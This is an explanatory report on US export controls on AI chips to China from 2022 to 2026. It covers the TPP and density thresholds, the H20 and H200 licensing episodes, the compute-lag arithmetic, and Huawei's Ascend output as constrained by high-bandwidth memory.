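# US chip export controls and China's construction speed: what each does to the AI gap

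## Why AI needs chips, electricity and permits

Companies train and run advanced artificial intelligence on specialised chips. They install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the chips to China. China adds electricity supply far faster than the United States does, and some people argue that this speed makes up for its weaker and scarcer chips.

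The two remaining questions are how the US chip export controls affect the capability gap, meaning how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, and whether China's faster construction offsets the controls.

Export controls and construction speed both affect compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. Compute depends on a long chain of factories, power plants and approvals, and a delay at any point can hold up the rest.

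### What an AI chip consists of

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that a customer buys. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, divides the package into two core components. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, stores the data and moves it in and out of the logic die fast enough to keep it working. Logic and memory sit side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with thousands of tiny copper connections. Joining them is called packaging.

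A designer can make a chip more powerful by packing the transistors more densely, enlarging the logic die, or putting more dies into one package. The gains multiply, but each method has a limit. Density depends on the factory's manufacturing process. A single logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres. Large dies become wasteful well before that, because every factory leaves some defects scattered across the wafer, the disc of silicon it cuts into dies. If half the dies of a given size are free of defects, only about a quarter of dies twice that size will be. Designers therefore combine dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two logic dies of roughly the maximum size with eight stacks of HBM.

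Hardly any company does more than one or two of these jobs. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs them and leaves the manufacturing to others, as do Google, Amazon and AMD. The design alone takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and produces a set of files describing the chip's physical layout. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then fabricates almost all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Three firms supply most of the HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC also combines the memory and logic, though Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists specialist packaging and testing firms too, such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States. The factories depend on equipment makers, above all ASML in the Netherlands, the only company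 that builds extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features onto silicon.

China has its own, weaker version of this chain. Huawei designs the chips, SMIC fabricates the logic dies, and the memory maker CXMT is expanding its production of HBM. SMIC must work without EUV machines, which export controls keep out of China. According to Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

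### Why training and running models both take compute

Training, the process in which a model learns patterns from data, requires a huge amount of arithmetic. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes around 10^26 calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, can in theory do about 2,000 trillion calculations a second at 8-bit precision. At that rate, one H100 would need some 1,600 years, and 100,000 of them would need just under six days. A real training run takes a good deal longer because chips sometimes wait for data or break down.

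Developers spend more on compute for experiments, failed attempts and models they never release than on compute for the final training run. Ostrovsky estimates that the final run accounts for less than a quarter of spending on research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer short of chips therefore has to train smaller models and test fewer ideas.

Running a trained model for users, called inference, also takes compute. One chatbot reply takes something like 100 trillion calculations, which is tiny compared with a training run, but a trillion replies add up to another 10^26 calculations. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, so it reaches that total once each of them has sent a thousand messages. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, need considerably more compute per request because they read more, reason for longer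 and write more than a chatbot does.

### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ so much in processing power that simply counting them is of little use. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the on-paper processing power of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of how many chips each designer has shipped, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

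American export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 16,000, as does one that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so their 8-bit and 16-bit speeds usually give about the same TPP.

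A more important limitation of H100e is that it leaves out memory. Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, as IFP, an American think tank, points out, so their processing power is equal. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of more advanced memory, compared with the H100's 80 gigabytes, which makes it better for inference.

Memory speed can limit how fast a model generates text. The model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set by training, from memory. Suppose the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory can deliver 4 terabytes a second. Each full reading then takes a fortieth of a second, so a single user gets at most forty tokens a second by this method, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users with each reading. When processing a user's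 prompt, the chip can work on all of it at once, so arithmetic is more often the limit.

Large models also run across many chips, which have to exchange results and wait for one another. *LIMINAL*, the performance model in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), therefore describes hardware by its compute, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay when chips synchronise. H100e measures only compute. It also omits software, which determines how much of a chip's rated performance customers get in practice. Nvidia has an advantage in software because of its long head start.

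These omissions can be large. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute, measured in 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6-fold. H100e is still the best single number for comparing countries, because an AI chip's basic job is to perform operations and estimates exist for nearly every major designer. It works better for comparing totals than for choosing between two chips for a particular task.

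Any national total may include chips still sitting in a warehouse, because the database counts chips that are delivered and ready to install.

### What a data centre needs before it can run

A developer first needs land. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas, for example, occupies 875 acres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the campus's cost at $32 billion for construction and computing equipment, its workforce at a few thousand, and its construction time at around two years. The campus will need roughly as much electricity as Seattle uses.

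The developer also needs permits to build and operate. These cover matters such as land use, environmental effects and air quality, and they affect a project's engineering as well as its schedule. Most large sites have diesel generators, for example, but in the United States a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year falls under major permitting requirements, and a gigawatt of generators could reach that limit within hours. Operators therefore keep diesel for emergencies and usually burn natural gas if they want their own main power supply.

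Electricity can come from the grid or from a power plant on the site, and many projects use both. Before connecting a project to the grid, the utility has to study how the new load would affect its network, approve it, and build any missing lines and substations. The plan for Abilene was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Time to power is the interval from the start of a project until its servers can draw electricity, and it is the figure to use when comparing how fast two countries build.

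The electricity that chips use turns into heat, which data centres must remove. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 Blackwell chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and carries the heat to a separate water circuit. Large chillers or cooling towers then release it outdoors.

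Published power figures for the same site can differ widely depending on what they include. IT power is the electricity that a data centre can supply to its servers. The whole facility needs 20 to 50% more, according to Epoch AI, mainly for cooling. The AI chips get only part of the IT power, because servers also contain ordinary processors and networking equipment. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, of which the chips accounted for 11.8 gigawatts. As a rule of thumb, a modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them need 100 megawatts, and the whole site needs 200 to 250 megawatts.

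### The scarcest input sets the pace

These inputs do not substitute for one another in the short run. The compute a site can run is limited by the number of chips it has or the number it can power and cool, whichever is smaller. A company with 100,000 chips and enough power for 60,000 can run 60,000. Buying another 20,000 chips would add nothing, while more power would help at once. If the company instead had 60,000 chips and enough power for 100,000, it would need more chips, and another power station would add nothing.

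Chip production also grows only as fast as its slowest input. Epoch AI judged that in late 2025 this was perhaps high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For American data centres, Ostrovsky identifies grid connections as the bottleneck and describes companies turning to on-site gas to get around it. Electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it, so operators who can afford the chips can generally afford the power, but they have trouble getting it where they need it by the time they need it.

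Delays matter because AI chips become outdated. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. A year spent waiting for a substation uses up about a quarter of that time.

An advantage in one input therefore helps either country only as much as its supply of the others allows. How much China's advantage in electricity helps it depends on whether it has chips sitting idle for lack of power.

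### Turning a compute ratio into years

It is easy to say that one country has ten times the compute of another, and hard to know whether that is a little or a lot. Because compute grows so quickly, one can express the ratio as a delay. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and both multiply their compute by a factor g every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g^t = R. Solving for t gives the lag:

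**lag in years = ln R / ln g**

The usual figure for g comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The stock had reached 17.1 million H100e by the end of 2025. With R = 10 and g = 3.3, the lag is 2.30 / 1.19, or 1.9 years.

The quarterly series published by Stanford HAI allows a rough check. The world's stock grew about tenfold, from 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023 to 16.5 million in the third quarter of 2025. That growth took seven quarters, slightly less time than the formula gives. The stock more than quadrupled during 2024, though some of that increase is an artefact, because the data began to include Amazon, AMD and Huawei that year.

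Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This is the growth of new supply, where 3.3 describes the accumulated stock, but if new supply keeps growing at a steady rate the stock ends up growing at the same rate. The 2.6-fold rise over the latest year suggests that it is already close. A lower g makes every lag longer:

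| Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's (R) | Lag if g = 3.3 | Lag if g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 5 | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 25 | 2.7 years | 3.5 years |

Large ratios turn into fairly modest delays, so uncertainty about the ratios has a limited effect on the estimated lag. An estimate of R that is 50% too high overstates the lag by only about four months at the faster rate. For the same reason, a follower that doubles its compute overnight gains only seven to nine months.

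The formula also assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate. If the follower's compute grows more slowly, the ratio and the lag both increase every year. If it grows faster, the follower will eventually catch up. A follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and grows fivefold a year, while the leader grows 3.3-fold, would need five and a half years. The formula covers only the lag in compute. A developer that has better methods, or trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, may be less far behind in what its models can do.

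## What the United States stopped selling to China, 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, has rewritten its rules on AI chips almost every year since 2022. Until early 2025, each new rule restricted more exports. The government then banned one Nvidia chip, allowed it again three months later, and has since allowed a much more powerful one.

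BIS sets technical limits, and a company needs a licence to sell China a chip that exceeds them. BIS also announces how it will judge licence applications. It refuses nearly all of them under a "presumption of denial", but under case-by-case review a seller who meets the conditions has a real chance of approval. BIS can therefore loosen the controls without changing the technical limits, as it did in January 2026.

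### October 2022: chips and chipmaking equipment

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting sales to China of advanced chips, equipment for making them, and goods meant for supercomputers there. The bureau cited China's military modernisation, in particular "military-civil fusion", the policy of putting civilian technology to military use.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only goods leaving the United States would have missed most of them. BIS therefore also claimed authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software, which includes nearly all advanced chips made abroad.

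The equipment controls were meant to stop China from making the chips itself. American firms needed a licence to supply any Chinese factory that makes logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or more advanced, or memory chips beyond certain limits. American citizens also needed a licence to help such a factory. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment, added their own controls in 2023.

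### Total processing performance for the A100, H100 and H20

The chip limits are based on total processing performance (TPP), which is speed multiplied by bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The rules use the "dense" speed. Nvidia often advertises a speed twice as high, which a chip reaches only if it can skip half of the numbers because they are zero.

Nvidia rates the A100, released in 2020, at 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its 16-bit rate is 312 trillion, which gives the same TPP (312 × 16). The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 15,832, and the H20 does 296 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.

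The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 by this calculation and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 just met both conditions. Nvidia made a version of the H100 that met only the first, and sold it legally in China as the H800. Nvidia had slowed the chip's links to other chips from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 but left its processing power unchanged, at more than three times the rule's TPP threshold.

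Slower links do some harm, because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results. Engineers can avoid part of that harm by arranging the work to send less data between chips, so the link speed that the rule had restricted was the easier property to work around.

### October 2023: the density limit, and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on interconnect speed. Any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which ended sales of the H800.

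That left another obvious way out. A designer could make small chips that each stayed under 4,800 and let the customer connect a great many of them. BIS closed it with a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die in square millimetres. A small chip has a low TPP, but if it uses advanced technology its density is still high. For data-centre chips the limits work together:

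- a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence at any density;
- a TPP of 2,400 or more needs one if the density is at least 1.6;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more needs one if the density is at least 3.2.

BIS restricted chips with a performance density of 5.92 or more as strictly as chips with a total processing performance above 4,800, and gave the chips in between a somewhat easier procedure.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
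|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under these limits. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with most of the processing power disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 is below 2,400, so the second limit does not apply. The TPP is above 1,600, but dividing it by the die area gives a density of 2.9, which is too low for the third limit.

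Nvidia could restore the fast links, since BIS no longer restricted them, and it could add memory. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's processing power but a fifth more memory bandwidth. It is poor for training, but it can match or beat an H100 at generating text, which depends more on memory speed. The 2023 rule therefore limited the training of models in China much more than the running of them.

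### December 2024: high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to HBM sold separately. It restricted HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a limit that every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The rule targeted Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, who were buying stacks from South Korea to package with their own logic dies.

According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), the United States gave Chinese companies time to stockpile memory before its controls took effect. American officials signalled the controls for nine months before announcing them, then waited another month to apply them. Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung during those nine months, and Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million in the final month. An Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip, uses eight stacks, so 13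 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

The rule also did not cover memory already built into a finished AI chip. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, which Chinese buyers could import legally and take apart for the memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by AI Frontiers, judges that this trade has stopped. BIS also kept CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, off the list of companies that need a special licence to buy American goods, after Japan lobbied on behalf of one of CXMT's equipment suppliers.

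A month's notice is normal in rule-making and helps win allies' support. But because memory stacks are small and durable, the notice gave Chinese firms time to buy more than a year's supply.

### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

By the start of 2025 China could not legally buy the best chips, but most other countries could buy them and pass them on. In its last days the Biden administration tried to control the worldwide supply through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule left the United States and 18 close allies largely free to buy, and gave about 120 other countries national allowances of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained cut off.

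In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It called the rule burdensome and damaging to relations with countries in the middle group. The withdrawal did not change direct sales to China, but it meant that the national allowances never took effect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued another rule the same week, on due diligence by chip factories, and this one stayed in force. TSMC had unknowingly made large numbers of dies for Huawei. Factories must now presume that an advanced logic die is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches that it is not.

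### 2025: the H20 banned, allowed and refused

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth, which were the H20's strengths. BIS set this requirement in a letter to Nvidia, without publishing a new threshold. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

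At the reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 per chip, those sales come to between 300,000 and 400,000 chips. They equal only about 50,000 H100s in processing power, so the number of chips is a poor measure of these sales. In memory bandwidth, they would equal more than 350,000 H100s.

The ban lasted three months. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records that some members of Congress objected to President Trump negotiating over export controls with China in this way.

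By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the H20. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

### The H200 decision and its terms

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for export to China. McGuire puts its processing power at more than six times the H20's. The H200 is less powerful than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the government continued to withhold from China.

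The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. These limits closely fit AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, but the Blackwell B200 exceeds the first, with a TPP of about 36,000.

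An exporter must meet several conditions. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to qualify. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that production for China will not take factory capacity from other customers' chips. Shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) explains.

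The easier review applies to exports from the United States, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). H200s from Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China. This route fits the testing requirement and lets the government collect a 25% tariff when the chips arrive. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

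### How many H200s reached China

The US government approved the sale of far more chips to China than China received. The best American evidence is the licensing records that Republicans in Congress released in November 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000.

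ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) gives the exact total as 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs, across 21 applications up to 11 May 2026. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with ties to the Chinese military. BIS cut the requested amounts. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sought to sell Tencent 445,000 in a single application.

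An H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as about 1.3. The approved chips would therefore have totaled at least 880,000 H100e, or about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Few H200s shipped for months. In late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped" in its records. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified in July that shipments had begun but there had been "very few".

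The Chinese government was the obstacle, because every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of Nvidia chips for training models, but should use Chinese chips first for running them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report in *The Information* that the total might be fewer than 200,000 chips.

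The first sizeable deliveries of H200s came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance of chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each.

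A stockpile of that size would need somewhat more than a gigawatt of electricity, including cooling and other overhead. Mainland China could probably supply that much. An import policy is keeping these chips idle, so they provide little evidence about whether China's grid gives it an advantage.

Nvidia's accounts show that it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each chip cost $25,000 to $35,000, that is roughly 70,000 to 95,000 chips. Earlier shipments were tiny, so by then Nvidia had probably sold China about a tenth of the approved number, and most of the chips in Hong Kong were probably still unsold.

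On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping US-approved AI chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The day before, BIS had issued a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned as chief executive the previous week.

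Weaker chips are still legal to sell to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price. A card that needs no licence must have a TPP below 4,800, so 3 million of them would provide less than about 900,000 H100e of processing power. That upper bound counts cards ordered, not delivered, and Beijing could hold these cards up too. But it is about as much processing power as all the H200-class chips that BIS had approved by May.

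### The dispute over selling chips to China

Supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Programmers who use Nvidia's chips write for Nvidia's software, and moving to another supplier means redoing much of that work. As long as Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, they have little reason to use Huawei's weaker chips, and Huawei misses out on the revenue and experience it needs to improve. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Kessler made a similar case for the January rule, saying that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

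Opponents of the sales focus on how much compute they would add. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The calculation is correct on these assumptions. Three million H200s equal 3 million H100e. In McGuire's most generous scenario, Huawei makes 4 million Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Each has about half the processing power of an H200 by Huawei's own specifications, so together they equal about 2 million H100e.

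Three million chips divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would give each company 750,000. A company that put all of its chips in one place would have a data centre nearly three times the size of the largest one operating when McGuire wrote. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

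Nvidia replies that the real quantities were far smaller, and that BIS attached strict conditions and approved only limited volumes. The approvals did come to less than a third of McGuire's three million. But sellers applied for 3.4 million, so the scenario was a fair guess at what they hoped to sell. Even the approved number was large compared with Chinese production. McGuire's middle estimate for Huawei's 2026 output is a million chips, or roughly 650,000 H100e.

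McGuire answers the argument about dependence by saying that Huawei is not a serious competitor to Nvidia and cannot become one soon, because export controls on equipment limit what Chinese factories can make. The disagreement is largely about whether an H200 replaces a Huawei chip or adds to it. If Chinese factories can sell everything they produce, each imported H200 gives China extra compute and takes no business from Huawei.

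Prices suggest that Chinese buyers had few good alternatives in 2026. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier.

Supporters of sales can answer that a shortage pushes a country to build its own industry. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua makes a similar argument about Nvidia's halt in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-owned *Global Times*. Ma expects a long interruption to speed up the move to domestic chips, because companies that planned to run models on H200s will have to change their plans. The argument is reasonable for software and for running models, where Chinese chips are already usable. It is weaker for manufacturing, where Chinese firms already had strong reasons to expand but lacked the machines.

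The Congressional Research Service notes another weakness in the case for sales, which is that China's government was already pursuing self-reliance and restricting foreign firms as Chinese ones improved. In line with this, officials let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserved the inference market for domestic suppliers. American sales cannot create much dependence if Beijing decides how many chips come in and what companies use them for.

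McGuire did not foresee this either. Soon after the December decision, he wrote that Beijing had almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic, to get approval for better chips. Washington then approved better chips, and Beijing held most of them in Hong Kong. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but protecting Huawei and other domestic suppliers now looks like the simpler explanation.

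American politicians remain divided over chip controls, but not along party lines. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 in January 2026 for a bill to require licences for exports of certain chips, despite White House opposition. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Nine days later Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that Washington would tighten them if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

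## Huawei's Ascend chips: what China can make for itself

Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the AI compute that China produces itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined processing power of 880,000 H100s. That is about as much as all the H200-class chips that BIS had approved for China by May. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the combined processing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia sells, with less than 4% of the processing power.

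### How the controls limit production

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints Huawei's logic dies with deep ultraviolet light. This light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, and is too coarse to print the smallest features in one pass. SMIC has to split the pattern for a single layer into several simpler ones and print them one after another, a method called multipatterning. Every extra pass takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before.

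SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process TSMC uses for Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser, and TSMC to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC through 2030. Chinese engineers have reportedly built partial EUV prototypes, but CEIAS judges in *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) that these are probably far from being reliable tools. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu (2025), repeated a warning in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time".

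Huawei can make up for low transistor density by using more silicon, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

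This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip has smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its main product in 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950, its 2026 chip, has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, this change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. Each wafer would also hold more dies, so SMIC would get about three times as many working dies per wafer. But the 950 has only half the processing power of an H100, compared with about three-quarters for the 910C.

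However, logic dies are no longer the tightest limit on Ascend production. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. They estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025.

Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Since the controls of December 2024, it has had to rely on its stockpile, smuggled memory and whatever Chinese factories can make. CXMT is three to four years behind the world's best memory makers, according to CEIAS. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

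The shortage has pushed up prices. Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for the version of the 950 that uses HBM, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed for the Huawei chip, Nvidia's B300 offered about 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. At the new price, the B300 offers about six times as much processing power and nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar.

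### Where the memory for 1.5 million chips comes from

Because memory is the limit, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip production by working out how much memory the company can get from each source, matching each type to a chip that can use it, and adding up the chips.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
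| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the rating of each type, about 0.5 H100e for the 950 and 0.76 for the 910C. Chips with foreign memory account for a third of the units and about two-fifths of the processing power. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei will have to replace most of that memory to keep its output from falling.

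These estimates were made before the end of the year, and some look high. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is Huawei's reported target. The estimate for smuggled memory is highly speculative, as Epoch AI admits. The 950DT may also be late. *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 中财网, cites analysts who expect volume supply only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. If no 950DTs arrive this year, Huawei's output falls to about 1.2 million chips and 720,000 H100e.

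That would lower Huawei's compute from just under 4% of Nvidia's to about 3%. At the end of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei, it reaches 6%. It is therefore much more certain that Huawei makes a small fraction of Nvidia's compute than exactly how many chips it makes.

Huawei's own announcements give a rough check on Epoch AI's estimates, which imply around a million 910Cs in two years. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the company had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs by September 2026. If all of these were full-size systems with 384 chips each, they would contain at least 384,000 chips. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimates because Huawei also sells the chip in smaller servers.

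### Output in 2028 with Chinese memory alone

Epoch AI also estimates how many chips Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of this memory in 2026 but only 65% in 2028, because other Chinese designers such as Cambricon will want more of it. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip.

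On these assumptions, Huawei would make the equivalent of around 1 million H100s in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. The gap would narrow from roughly 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, it would stay above 20-fold.

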